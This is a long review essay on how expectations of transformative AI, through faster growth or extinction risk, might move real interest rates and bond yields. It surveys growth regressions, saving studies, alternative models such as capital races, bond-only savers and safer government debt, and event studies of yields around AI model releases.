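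Several earlier studies contradict these results. Andrews and Farboodi list five that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates: Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024).

Chow and colleagues criticize work of this kind because backward-looking inflation models measure real rates badly, and because many studies use short-term rates, which often move in the opposite direction from growth because of central banks.

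The objection about short-term rates is the stronger of the two because it explains why the slope could have the wrong sign. Random errors in the inflation estimates add noise and lower R², but they don't turn a positive slope into a negative one. The errors would have to be related to growth to do that, for example if the models overestimated inflation mainly during booms. This may have happened, but someone would have to show it for each study.

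The longest historical record is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), Cowen noted that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries, despite periods of high productivity growth such as the 1920s. The industrial revolution raised growth roughly tenfold, which makes it the closest precedent for transformative AI, yet Schmelzing's estimates show real rates declining steadily across it. Chow and colleagues reply that governments became safer borrowers and people became more patient. These changes could explain the decline, because growth rose from almost nothing to only one or two percent a year. With γ = 1, the theory predicts that this would raise real rates by only one or two percentage points, and a fall in default risk could easily have hidden the increase.

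A more recent boom fits the theory better. Klein (2026) recounts in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from an earlier trend of 1.7%. Based on interest rates in that period, he argues that real rates in August 2026 were lower than a similar boom would justify. However, this is only one episode, and it raised productivity growth by about two percentage points.

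### How people save when they expect to die

The best evidence that people who expect to die sooner save less comes from studies of individuals. A new AIDS therapy reached different parts of Malawi at different times, and Baranov and Kohler (2018) found that the resulting increase in life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave Malawians accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated, and those who received it invested more in farming and livestock. The second study better isolates the effect of expecting to live longer, because the AIDS therapy also kept people well enough to work, which gave them more money to save.

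Research on Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that lowers life expectancy to about 60, gives similar results. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, perhaps partly because they expected to become too ill to use a degree. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. In an American survey, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, after allowing for differences in income and attitudes to risk.

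These studies show that people consider how long they expect to live when they decide how much to invest, but not that interest rates respond. One person who stops saving has no effect on the rate, and several of the studies measure investment in schooling or livestock, not money that could be lent to a government. Someone who expects to die may keep saving for their children, a motive that extinction would remove, so extinction risk could affect saving more than an individual illness does. But a patient has good reason to believe a positive genetic test, whereas an investor who reads about extinction from AI may not believe it.

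Fear of nuclear war looks like a closer comparison, but Chow and colleagues have given contradictory accounts of the evidence. Their forum post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. Their 2023 paper says such people saved more, and cites a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod. The forum post is probably right, because Russett and Slemrod titled their 1993 article on the survey "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings". The 2023 paper also reports that in a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, Slemrod found less saving where people were more afraid of war.

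Even with the sign settled, these surveys provide little evidence about extinction. Most people who feared nuclear war probably imagined that some people would survive it, which gave them a reason to save more unless they expected the war to destroy their savings too.

The two kinds of risk can easily cancel out in bond prices. If γ is 2 and bonds still pay, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption lowers the real rate by about three points, while the same chance of extinction raises it by only one. Investors who feared AI but were unsure which kind of disaster it would bring could therefore push yields in either direction. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues say they searched the literature for studies of real rates and existential risk and found essentially nothing.

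### From 5% growth to 30%

Long-run growth forecasts in ordinary times are mostly between 0% and 5%, far below the 30% associated with transformative AI. If the relationship stayed linear, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% that investors were certain of would add about 15 percentage points to real rates at the average coefficient of 0.53. The smallest coefficient in the table would add about five points and the largest about 28. Even the smallest would take real rates above the 5% ceiling in the forum post's data, so the estimates could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion that investors aren't certain 30% growth is imminent.

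The true effect may be larger than these regressions suggest. A country that grows faster than others can borrow from them at close to the world interest rate, which weakens the link between its growth and its interest rates. If the whole world expected 30% growth, there would be no slower-growing countries to borrow from.

But nobody expects 30% growth with certainty, and a straight line can't be used to estimate how a 20% or 50% chance of it would affect real rates. That requires the Euler equation, in which the effect depends on how little an extra dollar would be worth after a boom. The regressions provide a rough check on that value through γ. With γ = 0.5, close to the regressions' average, an extra dollar would still be worth 27 cents after ten years of 30% growth, compared with seven cents when γ = 1. Using γ = 0.5 in the forum post's model lowers the effect of its baseline timeline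 on the 30-year rate from about three percentage points to about 2.4.

So the estimated γ makes only a modest difference. A bigger uncertainty is whether the same γ would apply after such a decade, when people would be on average 14 times richer than today. All the growth in these data came in economies where most people earned their income from work and bought roughly the same kinds of things from year to year.

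## Models in which fast AI leaves interest rates low

In their forum post, Chow and colleagues wrote that "every mainstream economic model" implies high real rates before either explosive growth or extinction. That is a fair description of models in which people keep working for wages and buy more of the things they already buy. But AI could create goods that no amount of money can buy today, and it could move most income from workers to the owners of machines. Some economists argue from these possibilities that rapid growth might leave real rates unchanged or lower them. Others think growth would make government debt safer, which would help bondholders even if the theory about saving is right.

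All of these objections concern growth, so they leave the effect of extinction risk intact.

### New goods and richer neighbours

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, but the economist Philip Trammell objects that this may not hold if growth brings new things to buy. A medieval king had all the food and servants he could use, so another chest of gold would have barely changed his life. If he had known that antibiotics would go on sale in ten years, he would have had good reason to save the gold.

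A small change to the formula captures this. Suppose satisfaction depends on how much people consume of each product, and the number of products grows at rate n. Consumption per product then grows at about g − n, and the rule becomes:

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

With γ = 1, ρ = 1% and consumption growing 30% a year, the real rate is 31% if nobody invents new products, and 1% if the number of products grows as fast as consumption. The rate would stay at 3% only if the number of products grew by 28% a year, or almost twelvefold in a decade, and people wanted the new products about as much as the old ones.

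The January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution quoted a related argument by the economics writer Nicholas Decker. He points out that growth consists partly of making more units from the same resources and partly of making things that were impossible before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and better. If AI greatly improved what people could buy without changing prices, a dollar would bring more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more, which would lower interest rates, so falling rates could be a sign that AI was coming.

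Better goods also make people richer, which limits when this happens. If everything doubles in quality at the same price, a dollar buys twice as much, but its owner is already enjoying twice as much. The future dollar is therefore worth more than today's only if γ is below one. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and at γ = 2 the future dollar is worth half as much as today's.

Inflation statistics further complicate Decker's case. Statisticians try to count a better television at the same price as a price cut, so the official price index would fall, and TIPS payments with it. If γ = 1 and quality improves by 10% a year, nominal yields stay the same while real yields rise by about ten percentage points. An investor would then make money by shorting TIPS but not by shorting ordinary Treasury bonds.

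Entirely new products are harder to account for in a price index. A statistician can compare this year's television with last year's, but the first antibiotic had no earlier price. The index therefore misses much of the gain, and measured real yields could stay low. But past growth also brought new products, and real rates in the cross-country regressions were still about half a point higher for each extra point of expected growth. Trammell's objection therefore succeeds only if AI brings more new products for each point of growth than past growth did.

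AI that does scientific research could produce treatments that add decades of healthy life. If these were expensive, an extra dollar might stay valuable, and people would save a great deal to buy them. But if everyone could easily afford them, an extra dollar would be worth little.

Relative consumption could also keep money valuable. Suppose people care only about having more than their neighbours. If they want to be $1,000 ahead, then $1,000 is worth as much to them in a rich society as in a poor one, and growth doesn't raise the real rate at all. If they want to be 10% ahead, keeping that lead takes ten times as much money once everyone is ten times richer. A dollar is then worth a tenth as much to them, and the real rate rises one for one with growth, whatever γ is. The percentage version seems more realistic, since houses in the best neighbourhoods get more expensive as people get richer.

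The forum post's baseline timeline implies roughly a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years. If aligned AI had no effect on the value of money, that risk would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year rate, compared with three points when growth is also included.

### A race to own capital

New products change what money can buy after AI arrives. The other big uncertainty is who will have the money. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), that depends on what each household owned on the day AI arrived.

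In the model, AI takes over all human work at once, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of work doesn't change, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. A parameter λ sets how much each household's share of that control depends on the capital it owns. If λ is zero, every household gets an equal share, and the model is the same as Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ is one, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI workers. If λ is higher than one, the richest households get an even larger share.

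Maresca took one set of timelines from Ajeya Cotra and another from Metaculus, a forecasting website. With γ = 1, the model gives these interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived:

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
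| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The race has its biggest effect on one-year rates, which hardly respond to AI when wealth doesn't matter (λ = 0). Most of the rise appears once wealth matters at all, and making it matter more adds little.

Households in this model save about 80% of output at the start. Without the race, they would spend more than the economy produced for the first five to 12 years. Heavy saving normally pushes interest rates down, and it does reduce the return that firms earn on capital. But bond yields stay high because owning more capital also brings a larger share of AI workers' wages if AI arrives. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, and that the future wages of AI workers are worth four times the capital stock. With λ = 1, an extra dollar of capital then brings a 2% chance of an extra four dollars, which is worth eight cents. A bond brings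 no such chance, so it has to yield eight percentage points more than the ordinary return on capital. If it yielded less, everyone would borrow as much as possible to buy capital.

Since all households do the same, nobody ends up with a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less. He also calls the saving rates extreme and expects that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and a more gradual arrival of AI would make them less extreme.

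The high bond yields depend on the assumption that bonds don't count as wealth when households divide up the AI. If they did count, bonds would be as useful as capital for getting a share of the AI. Both would then have the same return, and households saving to get a larger share would push it down. The assumption looks too strong for short-term debt, since someone who owns a one-year Treasury bill can sell it and buy shares the same day. It is more reasonable for 30-year bonds, because interest rates in the model rise to about 35% after AI arrives, and an investor who still held long bonds would then have very little to exchange for other assets.

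The model also fixes the total number of AI workers, so households can only compete for a share of them. If savings could pay for more data centres and AI workers, some of that competition would become ordinary investment.

### Savers who can buy only bonds

In 2026 Maresca reached the opposite conclusion in a second paper. According to its abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that automates most human work can raise growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on bonds of all maturities fall, but only slightly, even if AI spreads quickly.

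The sign changes because the two models differ in who can buy capital. In the 2025 model every household can, so people who fear losing their wages buy it. In the newer model, some people live on their wages and can't buy risky investments. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, says these people save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their savings can only go into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down.

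The Ramsey rule gives the same result for such a worker. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, someone who expects their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year will accept a real rate of zero, even if the economy is growing at 11%.

The owners of capital would like to borrow from these workers at zero interest and earn over 20% on shares. In models where only some people own shares, risk limits this borrowing. Each extra dollar the owners borrow makes their wealth more volatile, and they stop when the expected return only just makes up for the added risk. The huge equity premium and the tiny safe rate are therefore closely connected.

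If such savers set the price of long bonds, the effect could be large. In the forum post's baseline, AI has a 64% chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it arrives, a 15% chance of being fatal. Suppose bondholders expect that AI, if they survive it, will halve their consumption compared with a world without it. With γ = 1, an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to them. Averaged over all outcomes, a dollar paid by a 30-year bond is worth about 45% more than it would be without AI, so the bond's real yield is about 1.2 points lower than without AI, instead of three points higher.

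*Wealth Inequality and Safe Asset Demand* (Ding and Jiang, 2026) describes an extreme version of this motive. When people face a high enough risk of extreme poverty, an asset protected from their personal misfortune can become infinitely valuable to them in advance. This requires neither growth nor uncertainty about the economy as a whole. Workers who could buy AI shares would have an alternative to safe assets. *Hedging the Singularity* considers whether such shares can insure people against AI.

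The bond fund manager PIMCO offers a less extreme version as one reason why yields have tended to fall when companies release new AI models. Households that fear for their jobs save more and want safe assets, so AI may lower neutral rates for some years even if it eventually raises growth. PIMCO contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology made most workers more productive and raised incomes widely. Share prices now suggest that a much smaller group will get most of the gains.

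Frightened workers may not have enough money to do this. People with little besides their wages own few Treasury bonds, apart from some held through pension funds. Workers who have already lost their jobs are more likely to spend savings than add to them, so the extra saving would be largest before AI arrives. It would also have to outweigh the wish of richer people to save less. Maresca thinks the newer and older models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and doesn't regard the newer one as a refutation of the older.

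### Uncertainty without losers

People might also save as a precaution because nobody knows how big an AI boom will be. Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how much this matters in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, starting from the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These companies' combined investment was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending projected through 2027 makes sense only if AI makes its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. They use share prices to estimate that the chance of another boom of that size is about 4% a year after 2030.

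Their calculations separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, and hold the second at the equivalent of γ = 1. In the most dramatic version, AI has taken over the whole economy and each boom raises consumption by about 93%. This adds around 3.7 percentage points a year to expected growth. The safe real rate responds as follows:

| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI booms | Safe rate with AI booms | Rise |
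|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

The expected return on wealth rises by about 3.7 points in every row. The more people dislike risk, the more of that increase comes from a higher equity premium rather than a higher safe rate. At a risk aversion of three, the equity premium rises by about three points and the safe rate by only half a point.

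But the safe rate never falls, because a possible boom makes people richer if it happens and leaves them as they were if it doesn't. An extra dollar therefore can't become more valuable to them than it would have been without AI. Uncertainty about the size of the boom can offset most of the rise in interest rates, but rates fall only if some bond buyers expect AI to make them poorer or want to save for some other reason.

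### Wealthy savers

Rich people may want wealth for its own sake, for instance because it brings status or power. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, includes this motive in a model with two groups. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists own all the capital and get satisfaction from both spending and wealth. As AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of income goes to the capitalists, who want to save it. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

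R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here W is the capitalists' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.25 to 1, the interest rate falls from 3.2% to 2%. If θ is zero, the rate stays at 4% however rich they become.

In this model, interest rates can be low while wages rise. Firms buy more ordinary machinery and buildings to go with the AI, which raises wages even though workers get a smaller share of total income.

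However, the low rate comes only at the end. While firms are building, their demand for funds pushes rates up, so someone who holds long bonds throughout loses money first. An economy that starts with little AI capital also reaches the high-capital state only if investors overvalue AI for long enough to fund the construction. If their optimism fades too soon, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

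Caballero presents his figures as illustrations, not estimates. Once the economy in his model settles, it no longer grows, and growth is the main thing that raises rates in the Ramsey rule. His formula therefore explains why rates might be low after an AI boom, but not why they would be low before or during one.

For Treasury yields to fall, wealthy savers must also want Treasury bonds in particular. In another paper, *The Safe-Debt Laffer Curve*, Caballero (2026) argues that to some extent they do. When the government pays investors more to hold its debt, rich recipients save part of the money in safe assets. In an illustrative calculation, each extra dollar of Treasury debt now adds only 18 cents to the supply of safe assets after allowing for this new demand, compared with 69 cents in 2015. But Caballero also estimates that, despite this demand, the cost of getting investors to absorb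 more debt rose from 78 to 204 basis points between early 2015 and the second quarter of 2026.

### Safer government debt

All the models so far leave out the government's finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that including these finances turns Treasury bonds into a bet on fast AI progress. Investors ultimately rely on future primary surpluses, the money left from taxes after all spending except interest, to repay the bonds. Faster growth would raise those surpluses and make the debt safer, so on this view the owner of a ten-year Treasury bond gains if AI succeeds.

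Their evidence comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The CBO calculates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth should likewise raise revenue much more than mandatory spending. Revenue rises as incomes grow and some taxpayers move into higher brackets. Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people reach 65. A retiree's initial Social Security benefit depends on past wages, but it then rises only with inflation, so benefits take decades to catch up with a richer economy.

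Lustig and his co-authors applied these differences to the CBO's 30-year budget forecast. An extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth raises the market value of the debt, about $32 trillion, by $1.3 trillion. An extra 0.5 points raises it by $6.5 trillion and lowers federal debt in 2055 from 172% of GDP to 124%. Their calculation lets real interest rates rise one for one with growth in the long run. Without that increase, the gains would be about twice as large. They accept that growth raises real rates but think the improvement in public finances outweighs this effect.

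#### The conflicting figures

The post gives two estimates of how far nominal yields would fall if markets fully priced in that extra 0.1 points of growth. The estimate is about 70 basis points in the main text and 101 in the notes. The post doesn't explain the difference, but different assumptions about the debt's average duration would account for it. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value. With a duration of four years, which Chow and colleagues used for privately held Treasury debt, that gain corresponds to a fall of 101 basis points. A fall of 70 would require a duration of almost six years.

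The post also gives two figures for the revenue elasticity (the percentage by which revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%), 1.07 in one passage and 1.53 in another. Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a study published by the German development bank KfW, takes 1.53 as the post's long-run estimate. A rough check supports 1.53, at least for the first decade. If federal revenue starts at about $5 trillion and grows by 4% a year, lowering annual growth by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $360 billion over ten years with an elasticity of one. The CBO's figure of $572 billion is nearly 1.6 times that.

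The difference affects how easily Congress could undo the gain. Lustig and colleagues warn that Congress might tie tax brackets to wages, which would push the elasticity towards one. This would remove about a third of the extra revenue if the elasticity is 1.53, but very little if it is 1.07, because nearly all the improvement then comes from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. Congress could still cut tax rates, as it did in 2001 and 2003, using up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

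#### How much bondholders would receive

Neither correction solves the main problem, which is the step from larger surpluses to higher bond prices. A Treasury bond pays fixed sums. If the government becomes richer, its lenders can be more confident of receiving those sums in money that has kept its value, but they don't receive any more. According to the post, one extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%. Yields would have to fall far below zero for bonds with a duration of four to six years to double in price. Taxpayers, or people who benefit from public spending, would get most of the government's extra money instead.

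Wachter and Wachter estimate a far smaller effect. They calculate that two extra points of growth would reduce American debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, compared with a future without AI, if primary deficits stayed the same. They think the lower risk of default could offset 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in the safe rate. That is one to two basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, compared with 70 or 101 for Lustig and colleagues. Bales assumes 30, though he calls this an upper bound that conflicts with ordinary growth theory.

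The smaller estimates are more believable for default risk, since investors already consider Treasury bonds very safe. But better public finances would reduce more than default risk. Lustig and colleagues attribute 39 of their 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up to own an asset as safe and easy to sell as a Treasury bond. Lower expected inflation wouldn't reduce real yields, so even if the whole estimate were right, TIPS yields would fall by only about 60 basis points.

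AI could also weaken public finances by putting people out of work. Bove (2026) reports on a study by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve in which AI saves the government $2.2 trillion by 2036, but the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of that, though the net effect may still be positive. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) models several combinations of faster growth, job losses and rising inequality. The Center Square, a news service that interviewed Elmendorf, reports that federal debt reaches about 126% of GDP by 2056 in the most severe scenario, which has permanent job losses and almost all income shifting to the owners of capital. That is still below the CBO's baseline of 175%.

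Expected inflation could also fall if AI lowers production costs. Christensen and Rudebusch write that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and the economist Stephen Miran think AI reduces inflation in this way. Warsh expects this to take time and has said that AI spending may raise measured prices over the coming year, Blockworks reported.

### What remains at 30% growth

Most of these models describe growth well below 30%. Maresca's second paper has growth of 11%, Wachter and Wachter expect about 7% in the long run, and Lustig and colleagues consider changes of one percentage point or less. Their results can't simply be scaled up to faster growth. Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds* tried this with three extra percentage points of growth and got a gain of $39 trillion on $32 trillion of debt, which its writer admitted was probably too good to be true.

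Better public finances can lower yields only by removing the premiums that investors already charge for default, inflation and the risk of holding long bonds. After ten years of 30% growth, today's debt would be about 7% of GDP if the government borrowed nothing more, so those premiums might disappear almost completely. But the effect of expected growth on real rates has no such limit. In the forum post's model, someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should expect the 30-year rate to be 6.5 percentage points higher, which is more than the 4.3% ten-year yield that Bales used as a starting point.

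Poverty among workers would also be easier to prevent. Wages are 64% of income in Maresca's 2025 model. After one year of 30% growth, workers who had lost all their wages would need 49% of total income to be as well off as before, and after ten years less than 5%. A modest tax on capital would then keep savings from becoming more valuable to them than before. If nobody shared the gains, though, workers could remain desperate for safe assets in an extremely rich economy. They would have most reason to buy bonds that mature within a few years of AI's arrival, when redistribution would be hardest.

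Caballero's wealth motive is the hardest to judge. His formula assumes that extra spending matters less to people as they get richer but extra wealth does not, so after enough growth the wish to accumulate could outweigh the effect of any growth rate on interest rates. That assumption may be harmless for modest changes in wealth, but there is little evidence about how people would behave if they were 14 times richer.

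| Channel | Real yields | Nominal yields | Holder of long bonds | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new products | Rise less, or not at all | Rise less, or not at all | Loses less | Persists only if new products multiply almost as fast as consumption |
| Better goods at the same price, γ = 1 | Rise | Unchanged | Loses on TIPS, not on ordinary bonds | Persists |
| Caring about a fixed dollar lead over others | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unaffected | Persists, but a proportional lead is more plausible |
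| Race to own capital | Rise | Rise | Loses | Persists |
| Workers who can buy only bonds | Fall | Fall | Gains | Persists only if workers receive almost none of the gains |
| Uncertainty about the size of the boom | Rise less | Rise less | Loses less | Persists, but doesn't reverse the rise |
| Wealthy savers | Rise during construction, then fall | Rise during construction, then fall | Loses, then gains | Unclear |
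| Safer government debt | Fall slightly | Fall more | Gains | Too small to outweigh the growth effect |
| Extinction risk | Rise | Rise | Loses | Does not depend on growth |

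## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Real yields have mostly fallen when companies released better AI models, though they should rise if AI progress raises expected growth or the risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first reported the falls in *Pricing Transformative AI* in July 2025. They had expected something different. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations.

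Andrews and Farboodi used 17 release dates from 2023 and 2024 in the September 2025 version of their paper. The July 2026 version uses 30, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

### How the study works

The 30 dates are those of major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. The releases became more frequent, with seven dates in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

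Investors may hear about a model early or take time to understand it, so the study measures yields over a window around each release. The shorter window runs from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after, about six weeks, and the longer one from 30 before to 30 after. These windows overlap. An average trading day falls in about two of the longer windows, or about four in 2025, so a simple average would count the same yield movements several times.

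To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi run a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. The regression estimates one typical effect for three days before a release, another for two days before, and so on. Adding these up gives the total change over the window. The method assumes every release affects yields in the same way, an assumption they acknowledge is imperfect.

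Plenty of other news moved bonds in these years, so they use a permutation test to estimate how often changes this large would happen by chance. The test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases, and runs the regression on each set. This works if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, which it may not be if one company hurries out a model because a rival has just released one.

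The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the yield data up to 199 trading days earlier or later. But it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release, so only 22 of the 30 dates can be used, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

### Falls in Treasury and TIPS yields

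Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. For ten-year bonds and the shorter window, the permutation test gives p-values of 0.01 or less for both Treasuries and TIPS. A p-value is the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. With the longer window, the p-values are 0.04 for Treasuries and 0.08 for TIPS.

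Anyone who tests many maturities will find some low p-values by luck. Andrews and Farboodi therefore calculate corrected p-values that cover all the bonds at once:

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

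Testing two windows also raises the chance of a false positive, and doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this. For all releases together, the doubled p-value is 0.078 with the permutation test and 0.16 with the time-shift test, so the evidence for an overall fall in yields is suggestive but not strong. The evidence is stronger for the "faster" releases, where the doubled p-values are 0.014 and 0.06 respectively.

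### Releases that changed AI forecasts

Andrews and Farboodi label releases "faster" or "slower" using forecasts from the website Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. A release is "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date over the 15-day window around it, and "slower" if it moved to a later one. There were 17 "faster" and 13 "slower" releases, and yields fell significantly only around the "faster" ones.

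That alone doesn't prove the two groups differ, since an effect can be significant in one group and just miss it in the other. A better test ranks the releases by how much the forecast moved and checks whether yields moved in the same order. For ten-year TIPS and the shorter window, the correlation is 0.61, so yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward more. The corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the longer window, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.44.

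Yields didn't rise after "slower" releases, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, the probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the average "faster" release and by 0.5 points around the average "slower" one. This is weak evidence, because most of the releases came after autumn 2023, by which time the probability was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

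### Less growth, or fewer extreme outcomes

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model with one representative saver to work out what investors might have concluded. They apply it to the real interest rate on loans that start ten years from now, which they calculate from TIPS yields. In the model, this rate falls by the same amount for loans of any length if investors expect less growth, or if they think an extreme outcome (extinction or a post-scarcity economy) is less likely each year. It falls more for longer loans if investors become less certain about growth.

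The rate fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. The fall was almost the same for shorter and longer loans, so in this model greater uncertainty explains almost none of it. If lower expected growth explains all of the fall and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points per release. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explains all of it, investors cut their estimate of the yearly probability of such an outcome by 0.098 points. The equivalent figure in the September 2025 version was 0.208 points.

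Either would be a strange reaction to good news about AI. A more capable model should bring both explosive growth and extinction closer, and under the standard theory, long-term yields should rise by about 10 basis points if the yearly probability of either rises by 0.1 percentage points. Disappointment among investors who had expected even better models would not explain why yields fell most when forecasters were most impressed.

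A model that behaved well might also make investors think extinction is less likely. That can't be the full explanation, because Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS of the same maturity. An extreme outcome that made money worthless would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should affect their prices equally.

The estimates look even stranger when multiplied by 30 releases, which gives a total fall of 1.47 points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in yearly probability. The first would remove most of the growth that people normally expect. The second would require investors to have started with a yearly probability of almost 3% in late 2022, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. That probability is not far below the average in Chow and colleagues' baseline timeline.

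However, these totals are probably too high. The model uses simple averages instead of the regression, so it counts the same fall in yields once for every window that contains it. Investors may also have revised their views in the opposite direction between releases.

### Closed and open-weight models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning that the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and sells access to it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many more open-weight models, including those of Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which anyone can download, modify and run. The paper covers 24 closed and 23 open models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

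Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The table gives the change in basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, with p-values in brackets:

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 (<0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (<0.01) |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (<0.01) |
| 10-year TIPS | −12.4 (0.03) | +6.5 (0.25) | 18.9 (0.02) |
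| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

When Björkegren combined all 47 models, the effect on yields was close to zero, so the claim that AI progress lowers yields depends on which releases one counts. He also split the releases by the model's quality, by its distance from the best model at the time, by the change in the Metaculus forecast and, for open models, by whether a Chinese company made them. None of these splits showed a consistent difference.

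The Metaculus result may not contradict Andrews and Farboodi. Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates also show a larger fall in yields when forecasts moved earlier, though they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but with less statistical significance.

Björkegren suggests why investors might treat open models differently from closed ones. Open models may spread the gains more widely, or lead more firms to borrow and invest in AI of their own. They may also seem more dangerous, and a higher perceived risk of extinction would raise yields.

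Open and closed releases often came within days of each other, which makes their effects on yields hard to separate. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta released Llama 3.3 the day after OpenAI released o1. The windows for such pairs are almost identical, so the regression can split one movement in yields into a rise and a fall only by comparing those weeks with periods when one kind of release came without the other. Björkegren's p-values are also slightly too low. In his own check, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 91% to 92% of the time.

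### Weak points in the evidence

The sample has only thirty events, and choosing them takes judgment. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi changed the date of xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024. They also replaced OpenAI's December 2024 release of o1 with the September 2024 preview. Both changes are defensible, but each shifts an event window by weeks.

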